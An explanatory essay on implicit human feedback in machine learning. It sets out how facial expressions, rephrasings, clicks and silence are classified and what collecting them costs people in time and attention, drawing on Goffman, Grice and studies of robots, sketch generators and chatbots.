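# Implicit human feedback: what people reveal without meaning to teach, and what it costs to collect

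## What counts as implicit human feedback?

Implicit human feedback is information about a machine's performance that people reveal without intending to teach the machine. It comes from faces, voices, gestures and ordinary use. Engineers want it because a learning machine needs some measure of how well it is doing, and often only the people around it can tell. Explicit feedback is a signal that a person gives deliberately to evaluate or instruct the machine, such as a star rating or a demonstration of the task.

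A robot vacuum drives into the same chair leg for the third time, and its owner scowls. The scowl shows displeasure and its timing suggests the cause, but it doesn't show what the vacuum should have done instead. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* that people also raise their eyebrows at cruise control and rebuke automatic doors, often without meaning to communicate with them.

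When someone asks a voice assistant for a timer, gets a song with "timer" in the title, and rephrases the request, the rephrasing shows that the first answer failed. It is also more informative than a scowl, because the new wording narrows down what the person wanted.

When someone passes over the first two search results and clicks the third, the click suggests that the third looked better than the two above it, based on their titles and snippets. Even that inference is uncertain, because the searcher may never have looked at the second result. The page behind the third may also turn out to be useless.

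The owner was annoyed, the speaker wanted a timer and the searcher wanted an answer, but none of them was trying to improve a product.

### What a learning machine needs from people

A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and a learning machine is designed to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose a robot vacuum receives +1 for every square metre of clean floor and −5 for every collision with the cat. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action, such as turning left, carrying on or going back to the dock, based on its sensor readings. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. The machine searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ,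 which is between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Someone has to supply the reward values. This is easy in chess, because the rules determine who won, but hard for a task like cleaning a living room, because the right way to do it depends on who lives there. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that defining a valid reward can be as hard as solving the problem, and that in matters of taste a true reward may not exist. The usual solution is to estimate the reward from what people like, using a model called a reward model.

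A reward model learns from examples with labels that record what each example is or how good it is, such as "relevant", "four out of five" or "reply A is better than reply B". Comparisons between two outputs, like the last of these, have become so common in training language models that, as Metz and colleagues observe, many people use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean only learning from comparisons. All these labels are explicit feedback, because people produced them deliberately. To train a reward model, implicit feedback has to yield a usable number from material that nobody produced for that purpose.

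### Three tests for "implicit"

Hardly anyone disputes that a star rating is explicit feedback and an involuntary scowl is implicit. A good deal of human behaviour falls between the two, and researchers classify it by at least three different tests, often without saying which one they are using.

The intent test classifies a signal by whether the person means it to teach the machine. Cui and colleagues use a version of this test, defining implicit feedback as the evaluative signals people naturally emit that are "not aimed at explicit communication". After surveying 141 papers, Metz and colleagues classify human feedback along nine dimensions, the first of which is intent. A person can intend to evaluate, instruct or describe, or can have no intention towards the machine. In their running example, the owner of a household robot evaluates by saying she disliked how it cleaned the furniture,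 instructs by telling it to use a different cleaner, and describes by explaining that wooden surfaces always need a special one. If she merely grimaces while the robot does the job badly, or quietly cleans the surface again after it has gone, she gives feedback without intending to teach.

The awareness test depends on whether the person knows that the signal will count as a judgement. In information retrieval, the research field behind search engines, one common definition treats a relevance judgement as explicit only if the person making it knows that the system will interpret it that way. The test is hard to apply because people may know only part of how a signal is used. A person may know that a camera is running without knowing that software scores her face, or know about the scoring without knowing that the scores change how the machine behaves. Cui and colleagues told the participants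 in their experiment only that their reactions were being recorded for research, so the participants knew about the recording but not about the scoring or its effect on the machine.

The form test is whether the signal needs a learned translation before a machine can use it. Metz and colleagues express this mathematically. An interface or sensor takes a measurement *m*, such as a button press, a slider position, a sentence or a few seconds of video. A translation function φ turns the measurement into a target T, which is the piece of behaviour the feedback concerns, and a value r that rates it.

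- For explicit feedback, φ(*m*) = *m*. A press on a button marked "bad" beside a particular action already contains both the target and the value, and the machine copies them.
- For implicit feedback, φ_θ(*m*) ≠ *m*. The subscript θ stands for the parameters of a statistical model, which has to interpret the measurement before it can serve as a reward. The paper's simplest example is a sentiment classifier, which takes in a remark and puts out −1, 0 or +1.

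This function is hard to apply to the scowl, where the measurement is video of the owner's face. To identify the target, the model has to infer that the scowl is about the collision with the chair leg, not the news on the radio. To assign the value, it has to infer how bad a scowl like this is. It can get either one right and the other wrong. A star rating attached to a particular cleaning run requires neither inference.

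All the tests count a scowl as implicit feedback, since it is unintended, mostly unwitting and hard to decode. They disagree about speech. One of the paper's own examples of an implicit channel is an owner who tells the robot, "I was not satisfied with the behavior". She is evaluating the robot deliberately and knowingly, so her remark is implicit only because it is a sentence, which is harder to use than a number. Metz and colleagues accept this result. Their scheme counts all unintentional feedback as implicit, but implicit feedback need not be unconscious, so the category also includes deliberate gestures and most spoken language.

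The scheme's heading for this dimension defines it as whether the person provides the feedback deliberately, but its formula concerns whether the measurement needs a model to interpret it. The dissatisfied owner's feedback is therefore explicit by the heading and implicit by the formula. Corrections are also hard to classify. The framework lists physical corrections as a way of instructing a robot, but it also lists correcting the robot's execution as an example of leaked information, meaning what an observer can infer from watching people without interacting with them directly. Both entries can be right, depending on why the person stepped in, which can't be determined from a description of the measurement.

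Facial expressions can also be either implicit or explicit feedback. Cui and colleagues contrast their experiment with earlier ones in which researchers asked participants to teach the machine with their facial expressions. A smile in those earlier studies needed as much decoding as any other smile, but it was explicit feedback because participants knew they were teaching the machine and intended to.

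Another weakness of the form test is that its result depends on the equipment. Suppose a carmaker programs its software to record a −1 against the preceding five seconds whenever a driver grabs the wheel. That rule is fixed and leaves nothing to learn, so the grab counts as explicit feedback under the formula, even though the driver was thinking about a lorry and didn't mean to give feedback.

### Older versions of the distinction

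Researchers of human and animal communication made similar distinctions long before anyone trained machines on facial expressions, and they found the weaknesses in those distinctions early.

The sociologist Goffman (1959), in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, distinguished the expressions a person *gives* from those a person *gives off*. People give expressions through words, or substitutes for words, that they use openly and only to convey their meaning. They give off expressions through a much wider range of actions, which others treat as signs of what the person is like, assuming the person acted for some reason other than to convey that information. The distinction depends on the purpose that onlookers assume.

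Goffman's best example comes from the Shetland Isles, where he did his fieldwork. A crofter's wife serves local dishes to a visitor from the mainland, who says he likes the food. While she listens, she watches how quickly he lifts his fork, how eagerly he eats and how much he seems to enjoy chewing, and uses these signs to check what he says. In modern terms, she has collected an explicit rating and an implicit one, and trusts the implicit one more. Goffman calls the situation asymmetrical because the guest is presumably aware of only one stream of his communication, while the hostess observes two.

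Goffman says his distinction is only initially valid, since people fake both kinds of expression. He calls lying with words deceit and staging what one gives off feigning. Islanders could watch a neighbour walk up to the cottage without his seeing them, and some of them enjoyed the moment just before the door when he replaced whatever expression he had on with a sociable one. Some visitors realised this and put on the sociable face a long way from the house. Goffman calls the result an information game, a potentially endless cycle of concealment, discovery and false revelation. He thought the witness would usually keep the advantage, because people are better at seeing through calculated spontaneity than at producing it. He was writing about human witnesses with a lifetime of practice, and a camera and a classifier may not have the same advantage.

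Witnesses also misread behavior that isn't faked. In the book's first edition, Goffman (1956) points out that an audience ready to accept small cues may read an embarrassing meaning into accidental gestures that had no meaning. A system that reads faces for feedback will make the same mistake, for example by treating a yawn near a robot vacuum as a judgment of the vacuum, when the yawn usually has nothing to do with it.

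The philosopher Grice's *Meaning* (1957) distinguishes two senses of the verb "to mean". Spots on the skin mean measles in the sense Grice calls natural meaning. If those spots meant measles, the patient had measles, and nobody meant anything by them. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full in the non-natural sense. Somebody meant something by the rings, and could have been mistaken about the bus being full. In Grice's analysis, a person means something non-naturally by producing it with the intention of affecting an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention.

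Grice then applies the analysis to frowning. A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure, and a deliberate frown meant to convey displeasure leads the onlooker to the same conclusion. Grice argues that recognising the intention behind the deliberate frown still matters, even though both frowns produce the same belief. If the onlooker can tell that the frown is deliberate but does not take it as meant to convey displeasure, he has little reason left to believe that the frowner is displeased.

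A face-reading model does not go through that reasoning. It has learned a function from muscle movements to a score, and the score is the same whether or not the person intended anything. It therefore treats every frown as a natural sign, even one that a user makes deliberately to help it.

In a third case Grice describes, a man leaves someone else's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. The man does not mean anything by the handkerchief in Grice's non-natural sense, because the trick works only if the detective fails to recognise his intention. A user who feigns disgust at a recommendation, hoping the system will take it for a real reaction, does the same. She is planting evidence, which differs both from giving off a reaction unintentionally and from communicating one openly.

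In one respect, natural meaning is a stricter standard than a collector of feedback can meet. If the owner frowned because of a toothache, the frown never meant displeasure with the vacuum, even if it looked that way. The collector works with how often similar frowns have followed bad events in past recordings.

Biologists distinguish signals from cues by their evolutionary history. Billings and Blumstein (2019) list several rival definitions of a signal. Maynard Smith and Harper define it as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response also evolved. Other definitions add that both parties must benefit on balance, or define communication as influence on behaviour. A cue is useful to the receiver but evolved for some other reason, so its informative role is a by-product, as *Honesty, reliability,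 and information content of floral signals* puts it in explaining how pollinators find flowers. *The Indexical Voice*, on vocal communication in primates, describes cues in nearly Goffman's words as information given off and signals as information given. Cartmill explicitly makes the comparison with Goffman.

*Emotional expression in human odour* considers whether the smell of a frightened person is a signal or a cue, and leans towards a cue. If the odour arises when microbes act on the breakdown products of stress hormones, a person could hardly produce it without being stressed, it would grow stronger with the fear, and it would appear whether or not anyone else was in the room. This mechanism is only a possibility, but it illustrates why people hope implicit feedback will be hard to fake: the underlying state itself produces it. Facial expressions are much easier to control. However, *The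 Indexical Voice* notes that a cue can evolve into a signal once its bearers begin to display or exaggerate it.

The biologist's distinction resembles the one used for implicit feedback, but it depends on the history of a species rather than on what one person is trying to do. Cui and colleagues mention a view in cognitive science that people use facial expressions as tools for regulating social life. If that is right, a scowl may well be an evolved signal to other humans. When an owner scowls at a vacuum cleaner, any response is one that an engineer built rather than one that evolved. The scowl still counts as implicit feedback because the owner doesn't intend to teach the machine.

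### Hard cases

The table applies the tests to six cases that people classify differently. The last column gives the verdict if intent decides.

| Case | Does the person mean to teach? | Does the person know it counts as a judgement? | Does it need a learned translation? | Verdict by intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply | Yes | Yes | No | Explicit |
| "No, I meant the other file", typed in a chat | No, the person wants the file | Often not | Yes | Implicit |
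| A driver takes the wheel from an assistance system | No, the driver wants to avoid something | Sometimes | The event needs none, the reason for it does | Implicit, if the system's driving prompted it |
| A worker's logged keystrokes | No | The worker may know of the logging and of nothing else | Yes | Behaviour trace, apart from reactions to a machine's output |
| Silence | Usually not | Usually not | It needs an assumption about why the person said nothing | Implicit or no feedback at all; explicit under an agreed rule |
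| A frown made on purpose for a machine that is watching | Yes | Yes | Yes | Explicit |

A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, but the user's decision to rate this reply after ignoring the previous forty is implicit. Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback that the system requests, on outputs it chooses, from feedback that people volunteer, mostly when a reply was very good or very bad. A model that treats volunteered ratings like requested ones will misjudge how strongly people felt.

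The remark "No, I meant the other file" is harder to classify because it is plainly an instruction to the machine. But the user gives it to get the right file opened, whereas teaching aims to change how the machine behaves on later occasions. She would have typed the same words to a program that couldn't learn. The remark also reveals that the previous reply was wrong, but she didn't write it to teach, so by intent it is implicit feedback. "In future, ask me when two files have similar names" would be explicit feedback, even though it would appear in the same chat window and need interpretation too.

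Grice's example of a policeman stopping a car also applies to the driver who seizes the wheel. The policeman can wave, which works because the motorist recognises what he wants, or stand in the car's way, which works regardless. Biologists draw a similar contrast. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* distinguishes signals from both cues and coercion, and gives a push as an example of something that is not a signal. Seizing the wheel is like a push because it moves the car without the system having to understand anything. Any information it provides about the system's driving is a by-product, and sometimes there is none, as when the driver simply wanted to leave at the next exit.

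Researchers are most tempted to find feedback that may not be there when a person is silent. Metz and colleagues accept that non-engagement can be read as silent agreement. That is reasonable when the person is watching, could easily object and usually does object when something goes wrong, but not when she has left the room. The recording is identical in both cases. It is also identical when a trainer deliberately doesn't press a button because she knows the rule that no press means "carry on", though her silence is then as explicit as a press.

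A person who knows a camera is recording her and frowns to make the system change course has given an explicit rating, or nearly one, in an inconvenient format. If she knows about the camera but isn't thinking of it, and frowns because the system annoyed her, her feedback is implicit.

### Reactions and behaviour traces

The tests so far cover how a signal reaches the machine, on the assumption that the signal is about the machine's performance. Much of what companies and researchers record is not. A behaviour trace is a record of what a person did, such as clicks, keystrokes or mouse movements, and it need not be a reaction to anything a machine produced.

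The search literature has long called both implicit feedback. *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference* (Kelly and Teevan, 2003) extends an earlier table of behaviours that can serve as implicit feedback, grouped by purpose. People examine things (they view, scroll, select), retain them (print, bookmark, delete), refer to them (quote, forward, cite), annotate them and create them. Kelly and Teevan added the last group, which includes "type" and "edit". The table also includes "rate", but they set it aside because it is explicit feedback.

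Typing is on the list because it is evidence of what interests the typist. One system that Kelly and Teevan describe monitored what people were writing and fetched documents on the same subject. The text may be very useful information about the writer, but it doesn't show what the writer thought of the system's output, because the system had not yet produced any.

A workable check for implicit feedback is to ask what the machine had just done that the person could be reacting to. A searcher who skips a result reacts to the search engine's ranking. A worker who types into a form unaided isn't reacting to any machine output, and her keystrokes show only how someone fills in a form. A machine could learn to imitate them, in which case they resemble a demonstration that nobody meant to give. But they don't show whether she did it well. In the terms of Metz and colleagues, the behaviour has no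 value, meaning no number to go with it. If her software suggested the next words and she deleted a suggestion, that deletion would be a reaction, but somebody would have to pick it out from everything else in the log.

The same behavior can be feedback on a system or only evidence of the user's taste. According to *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*, InfoScope, a 1993 program that filtered internet discussion groups, used three kinds of implicit evidence: whether the user read or ignored a message, whether he saved or deleted it, and whether he posted a follow-up. Ignoring a message gave a little feedback on the filter if the filter had selected that message, but otherwise revealed only the user's taste in messages.

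Traces can still help in interpreting feedback. Metz and colleagues suggest that the time a person spends thinking may indicate how much she knows, and that a system could use this as context when weighing her judgements.

### One term, several fields

The term "implicit feedback" therefore means different things in different papers. In search and recommendation, it is what a system learns by watching people's natural interactions with it, usually to infer their preferences. In robotics, it often means faces, gestures and tone of voice. Cui and colleagues point out that other researchers have used the term for magnetic signals from the brain and for the approval or disapproval implied when a trainer withholds explicit feedback. Metz and colleagues list error potentials, the brain's electrical response when a person notices a mistake, alongside gaze and facial expression as things people emit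 without intention. Their category of implicit form even includes ordinary sentences. A claim that "implicit feedback works" may thus rest on evidence about mouse clicks, smiles or brain signals, and evidence about one is weak support for a claim about another.

From here on, feedback counts as implicit when the person giving it does not mean to teach, as in the opening sentence. The main reason for using intent is that it bears most directly on how much effort feedback requires of the person. Composing a frown for a camera or dictating a rating aloud takes extra work, though the form test would group both with an involuntary scowl. Whether a signal needs a model to decode it affects the collector's expenses instead. Awareness is also a poor dividing line, because a strict awareness test would make all of a person's scowls explicit once she read the privacy notice, even if her face behaved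 exactly as before.

The obvious objection to defining implicit feedback by intention is that nobody can see an intention. Kelly and Teevan make a related complaint about the whole field, that observable behaviour does not necessarily reflect what the user wanted. A log or video may show the same frown twice, made with different intentions. People can also have mixed motives. A user may rephrase a request for a timer partly to get the timer set and partly in the hope that the assistant will do better tomorrow.

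Grice faced a version of this objection and declined to fill ordinary talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". He thought a plan stated beforehand was strong but not conclusive evidence of what a person intended. For feedback, the corresponding evidence is usually available in what the collector asked people to do and whether the interface invited a judgement. Cui and colleagues observe that people produce these reactions even when no learning takes place, which suggests another test. If the person would have done the same in front of a machine that could not learn, she was not teaching it. This test handles most mixed motives tolerably well. The user who wanted her timer, for example, would have rephrased the request anyway.

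Defining implicit feedback as what people reveal without meaning to teach does not handle every case. A person who knows that the camera is on may hold back a scowl because she wants to be left alone. She isn't trying to teach the machine, but her blank face is also not the one she would have made unobserved.

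## Why is it said to cost people no time or attention?

A person who scowls at a robot vacuum spends about a second doing it, and she would have spent that second with no camera in the room. The case for calling implicit feedback free starts from this observation and has three premises:

1. She would have reacted anyway.
2. Recording the reaction doesn't interrupt her.
3. She needs no instructions, because nobody is asking her to do anything.

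If all of these hold, collecting the reaction takes none of her time and none of her attention.

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) made an early version of the claim in *Learning via social awareness*. They trained a drawing program on people's facial expressions and called this "human-in-the-loop training without additional human effort", meaning that people's reactions shaped the program without anyone having to enter a rating. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) applies similar reasoning to conversation. A language model rereads its past exchanges and uses the user's next remark to judge whether each reply went well. Because the method needs no human annotators, it "scales freely as deployment data streams in".

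In *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Li (2024) claims more cautiously that people can give implicit feedback without special training and that it may tire them less. But Li also counts deliberate instruction, such as commanding a wheelchair by gesture, as implicit feedback. Gesturing may well be easier than pressing buttons, but it still takes time and attention.

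### The cost as a difference

The word "additional" in the claim by Jaques and colleagues makes the cost a comparison between two situations. Let C₁ be the time and attention a person spends when a machine collects her feedback. Let C₀ be what the same person would have spent, on the same day and with the same machine, if nothing had collected it. Then

added human cost = C₁ − C₀.

Anything she would have done in both situations cancels out, including the scowl and the minute she spends moving the chair out of the vacuum's way. Collecting the feedback can therefore take no extra time or attention from her, even if the machine wastes a good deal of her time.

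The difference has three parts:

C₁ − C₀ = s + i + l.

Here s is the extra effort of producing the signal, i is what she loses to interruptions, including the time it takes to return to her task, and l is what she puts into learning and setup. Each premise of the argument sets one of these to zero. Time and attention need to be counted separately, because someone who watches the vacuum while folding laundry may finish the laundry on schedule even though her attention was divided.

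"Free" here means that the person reacting spends no extra time or attention. The collector still has to buy sensors, obtain labelled examples and pay for computation. Feedback that is free in this sense can also be useless, like a recording of an empty kitchen. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied chat logs because asking users directly can be disruptive. Training a model on what users' follow-up remarks said, as well as on whether they were positive or negative, improved its performance on short test questions written by people, but not on longer, more complex ones.

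### What explicit feedback costs

The standard historical comparison is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. A person watches a program attempt a task and presses a button to rate its performance. One of the tasks was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

The program takes many small actions per second and people press late, so it has to work out which actions each press refers to. As Jaques and colleagues describe it, Knox and Stone modelled the delay with a gamma distribution, a curve that rises quickly and tails off slowly, and used it to spread each press over the preceding actions. For a press at time t, an action that lasted from t₁ to t₂ gets a share equal to the area under the curve between t − t₂ and t − t₁. If most presses come within a second of the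 action, one that ended five seconds before the press gets almost no share.

This is why training by button press demands constant attention. If a trainer looks away, then looks back to find the car stuck and presses "bad", she will blame whatever the car did in the last second, even if the mistake came earlier. She has to keep watching through long stretches when she has no feedback to give, so giving feedback takes up the whole session, however few times she presses.

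The burden on trainers also grows as training goes on. Li reports that non-specialist trainers can need a lot of time to learn the interface and what each operation means, that they easily become impatient, and that they gradually give less and worse feedback. Researchers have tried turning the task into a game, which Li says reduces weariness.

Ordinary products can't demand this kind of attention, so they offer a feedback button that users can ignore. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, write that only 1 to 3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This figure is thinly sourced. It comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, who offer no data of their own and cite a May 2024 blog post by Nebuly, a company that helps businesses learn how people use their chatbots. By February 2025, the AI Accelerator Institute's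 *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025), which announces a talk by a Nebuly employee, put the figure at less than 1%. Nebuly sells an alternative to waiting for ratings, so it has an interest in the number being low.

Meta has a better figure because it can count reactions in its own product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a Love Reaction, a heart that a user adds by pressing and holding on the message. (The paper calls this an implicit signal, but it is explicit because users give it deliberately.) This is a share of messages, while Nebuly's figure is a share of users, so the two can't be compared directly. They could both be right. If 2% of users ever rate anything, and those users rate one reply in twenty, then 0.1% of replies get a rating.

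These percentages show that ratings are scarce, not that they take users much time or attention. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on a million examples, a tenth of which were replies with a heart. That is at most 100,000 hearts, which took users about 56 hours in total at two seconds each. Users who ignored the button spent no time or attention on it. Relying on volunteers takes little of users' time but leaves the company short of data, because it has to go through something like 100 million messages to find 100,000 hearts.

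Feedback takes more of people's time and attention when a company prompts users for it or pays people to judge, rather than waiting for volunteers. Chang and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers were compensated for their time, but they still had to ask a chatbot at least three questions about a topic, spend at least 90 seconds doing so, and rate each answer before asking the next question. For a separate check on the quality of some trained models, Chang and colleagues spent $270 on human judgements of replies to 30 prompts, or $9 a prompt. Each prompt involved several judgements by more than one worker, so a single label cost less.

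### Does asking annoy people?

Chang and colleagues also write that frequent requests for ratings can make users less satisfied. This is plausible, but the source they cite is an odd choice. *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (Zhao, Harper and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment on MovieLens, a film website, with 1,508 users who each took part for at least a month. The experiment compared six algorithms for recommending films, and neither of the paper's two research questions is about how often a site should ask for ratings.

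The experiment does bear on the no-cost argument in another way. Two of the algorithms had the same core, a formula that scores film a for user u as

f = b₀ + b_u + b_a + U_u · V_a.

The b terms capture the overall average, how generous the user is and how popular the film is. U_u and V_a are short lists of numbers for the user and the film, and their product is high when the two match. One algorithm adjusted all these numbers to predict the ratings that users gave. The other adjusted them to predict whether users would take some positive action on a film. Recommendation research calls such actions implicit feedback.

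When the algorithm had learned from actions, people viewed more pages and interacted more with the recommendations. They also gave more low ratings, clicked "not interested" more often and put more effort into browsing. Zhao and colleagues found that negative actions and browsing effort were associated with lower satisfaction. An algorithm that blended both kinds of feedback kept the benefits and could reduce the extra browsing.

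Recording the actions took none of the users' time or attention, but recommendations based on them sent people through more pages. If C₁ covers only the collecting, C₁ − C₀ leaves out this extra browsing, as well as the time a machine saves people once it has learned something. Both omissions are reasonable when defining how much time and attention it takes to give feedback, but someone choosing between two recommenders would want to know about the browsing. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Keep The Positive in The Loop* that recommenders need to ask people what they prefer, because behaviour is known to be a biased guide to their preferences.

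MovieLens also shows that explicit feedback isn't always a burden. Its users spend most of their activity on the site rating films. Someone who rates every film she sees to keep a record, and would do so even if the site didn't use her ratings, gives explicit feedback with no extra time or attention. The formula favors collecting data from things people were doing anyway, which can include rating.

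### Learning to draw from people's faces

Drawing was a good subject for Jaques and colleagues to test whether a machine can learn without extra effort from people, because no rule defines when a drawing is charming. They started with Sketch RNN, a neural network already trained on a large collection of human doodles. It draws cats, crabs, rhinoceroses and other things as a series of pen strokes. To make a sketch, it turns a list of 128 numbers, called z, into strokes, so a different z produces a different sketch.

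The researchers first had to find out which expressions meant that someone liked a drawing. In a pilot study, seven people rated 30 sketches in total while software measured their expressions. Ratings rose with contentment (a correlation of 0.58) and amusement (0.55), and fell with concentration, which looks like frowning (−0.58), and sadness (−0.41).

Next, 28 people looked at 334 sketches on a website that recorded them through their webcams. The software scored each expression relative to that person's average, since some people look gloomy at rest. The researchers trained one network, D, to predict from z how people's faces would respond to the sketch. They trained a second network, G, to change a random z into a new list z′ for which D predicted a better response. G's training penalty was −log D(z′), which shrinks as the predicted response improves. They left the drawing network unchanged,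 and G learned to give it inputs that produced the kinds of sketches that made people smile.

This worked with only 63 to 69 sketches for each kind of object. The cats gained whiskers and bigger, smiling faces, and the rhinoceroses became recognizable. In a double-blind test with 76 people and 536 sketches, the new sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness than the originals. Contentment and concentration also changed in the intended direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. In a second test, 79 people chose between pairs of sketches and preferred the new ones about 62% of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770).

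So the faces carried usable information. Whether people gave it "without additional human effort" depends on what their effort is compared with. The 28 people did less work than if they had rated the same 334 sketches by hand. But they had come to the website to look at sketches for an experiment and would presumably have done something else without it, so C₀ includes no sketch-viewing and the whole visit was additional effort. The pilot also needed explicit ratings to establish that contentment was good and concentration was bad.

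The claim fits better in the future that Jaques and colleagues imagine, where a home assistant hears frustration in the voice of someone who was already talking to it and learns not to repeat whatever caused the frustration. Their experiment shows that a machine can learn from facial expressions, but not that people at home would provide them without spending extra time or attention. That depends on how people react when nobody has recruited them to look.

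### Reactions to a robot's mistakes

In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) tested whether people react without being asked to. Eleven adults each taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance in which you put one limb in, take it out and shake it about. The robot tracked their movements through a motion sensor, repeated what it had learned, and asked whether it had done the dance correctly, to which the participant answered "affirmative" or "negative". By design, the robot got a limb wrong at some point, either adding three moves or skipping most of them.

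The researchers told participants that the study was about how well people could teach a robot. They were actually studying what participants' faces and bodies did while the robot performed. Two people went through the videos and counted smiles, frowns, sighs, nods and so on. The table gives some of the averages per limb performed.

| Behaviour | When the robot was right | When the robot was wrong |
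|---|---|---|
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Scrunched eyebrows | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Glance away | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Head nod | 0.07 | 0.13 |

People do react unprompted, and they frown more at mistakes. Smiles and nods also roughly doubled when the robot was wrong, which does not fit well with the conclusion of Hayes and colleagues that smiles and nods seem common when the robot is doing well. They suggest that some people find a robot's first mistake funny, which would explain the smiles. The counts may also have risen because they are per limb, regardless of the performance's length, and a limb with three extra moves leaves more time for every kind of behaviour. Hayes and colleagues sensibly did not run significance tests, since they had only eleven participants.

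Participants produced about 32 of the listed behaviours on average, but the number varied widely. One produced 77.5 (presumably an average of the two coders' counts), and their verdict was fairly easy to guess in advance. Three stood still with the same expression throughout and produced hardly any, even when they then told the robot it had made a mistake. Another participant frowned, sighed, closed their eyes, looked away and frowned again, then told the robot it had done the dance correctly.

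None of this takes more of people's time or attention, but it does reduce the amount of feedback. With an average of 0.53 frowns per wrongly performed limb, at least 47% of those performances drew no frown. A robot that learned only from frowns would also learn mostly from expressive people, and would end up suiting them.

The participants were also paying attention, because the robot had asked them to watch it and was about to ask for a verdict, but some stopped paying attention after it made a mistake. One looked away while the robot correctly performed an entire limb. Two looked at something else, and one of them walked over to a desk to fetch the instruction sheet. The people Cui and colleagues recorded were attentive too, since they were being paid to watch. Someone cooking dinner while a robot tidies the next room will miss many of its mistakes and so won't react to them.

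This makes the first premise more secure for some reactions than for others. A person who asks for a timer and gets a song will rephrase the request even if she is busy, because otherwise she won't have a timer, but she has no such reason to frown. Reactions that are part of getting the task done are therefore more reliable than facial expressions, which depend on who is there, whether they are looking and how expressive their faces are.

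### When people know about the recording

Hayes and colleagues hid the purpose of their study because they feared that participants would behave differently if they knew it. No participant guessed it, although one with a background in psychology was suspicious. Cui and colleagues also didn't tell participants that software would score their faces. Much of the evidence for natural reactions therefore comes from people who knew there was a camera but didn't know what it was for. The owner of a household robot marketed for its ability to read faces would know what its camera was for.

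The webcams in the sketching experiment affected some of the expressions they recorded. Jaques and colleagues noticed people smiling at the idea of a computer that draws, and at their own faces on the screen. One person beamed at a drawing no better than a scribble. The more sketches people had seen, the sadder they looked (a correlation of 0.25) and the less they concentrated (−0.16). Both correlations are weak, and boredom could explain them. Neither experiment compared people who knew that a machine was learning from their reactions with people who didn't, so how much this knowledge affects reactions is unknown.

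Any such effect matters for people's time and attention as well as for the quality of the data. Goffman's islanders made a small effort when they put on a sociable face before reaching the cottage door, as does anyone who keeps her face neutral because a camera is on. An owner who discovers that scowling makes the vacuum change course may instead start watching it so that she can scowl at the right moment. In both cases s is no longer zero, and in the second the owner is deliberately training the vacuum, using her face as a button. Something similar happened in the dance study, where one participant said they had once changed their inflection on the word "affirmative" and concluded from the lack of any response that the robot had not really understood.

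Whether feedback can be recorded without interrupting people or giving them instructions depends on the sensor. Software can log mouse movements without the user doing anything. Chang and colleagues recorded mouse movements and also used ordinary webcams to track where people looked, which required some cooperation. Workers had to calibrate the eye-tracking at the start of each session and keep their heads inside a green box on the screen, so it took set-up time and a little continuing attention.

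### One robot that asks and one that watches

Suppose a household robot could use feedback on 20 things it does each day. If it asks its owner to rate each one, and a rating takes her five seconds, she spends 100 seconds a day on ratings, or about ten hours a year. If it also takes her ten seconds after each request to get back to what she was doing, the total is five minutes a day, or about 30 hours a year.

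A second robot watches her face through a camera instead of asking her questions. The camera takes five minutes to set up and only has to be set up once. Suppose she is in the room and watching during five of the 20 events, and visibly reacts to two of those five.

| Robot | Her time per day | Her time in the first year | Signals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks 20 times | 5 minutes | About 30 hours | 20 ratings |
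| Watches | None after set-up | 5 minutes | 2 reactions |
| Asks twice | 30 seconds | About 3 hours | 2 ratings |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a fair comparison must count signals as well as hours. Watching seems to save 30 hours a year, but it also yields a tenth as many signals as asking. A robot that asked only twice a day would get as many signals as the one that watches, for about three hours a year, and the ratings it collected would need no decoding.

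Even the three-hour saving depends on the owner forgetting about the camera. If she thinks about it ten times a day for three seconds each time, perhaps wondering what expression she is making, she spends 30 seconds a day on it, the same amount of time the robot that asks twice would have taken.

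## How can a machine learn from someone who is not trying to teach it?

A household robot might record its owner scowling twice in one day. Before it can use those recordings to change its behaviour, it has to estimate what she was reacting to and how much she minded. Cui and colleagues formulated this as a mathematical problem, designed a general method for solving it, and tried the method on people watching a simulated taxi.

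### A reward the machine cannot see

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the machine receives a reward after every step. Cui and colleagues take that number away. The reward function now belongs to the person watching, and they write it R^H, with H for human. The machine gets reactions instead. An observation function, Ξ, gives the probability of each possible reaction x, given what the machine has done so far and what the person wants:

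Ξ(x | states and actions so far, R^H).

The machine knows what it did and records x. It has to infer R^H from these, then find the policy with the highest expected total reward under R^H. The problem resembles a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for a machine that can't see everything about its surroundings. Here the hidden part is what the person wants.

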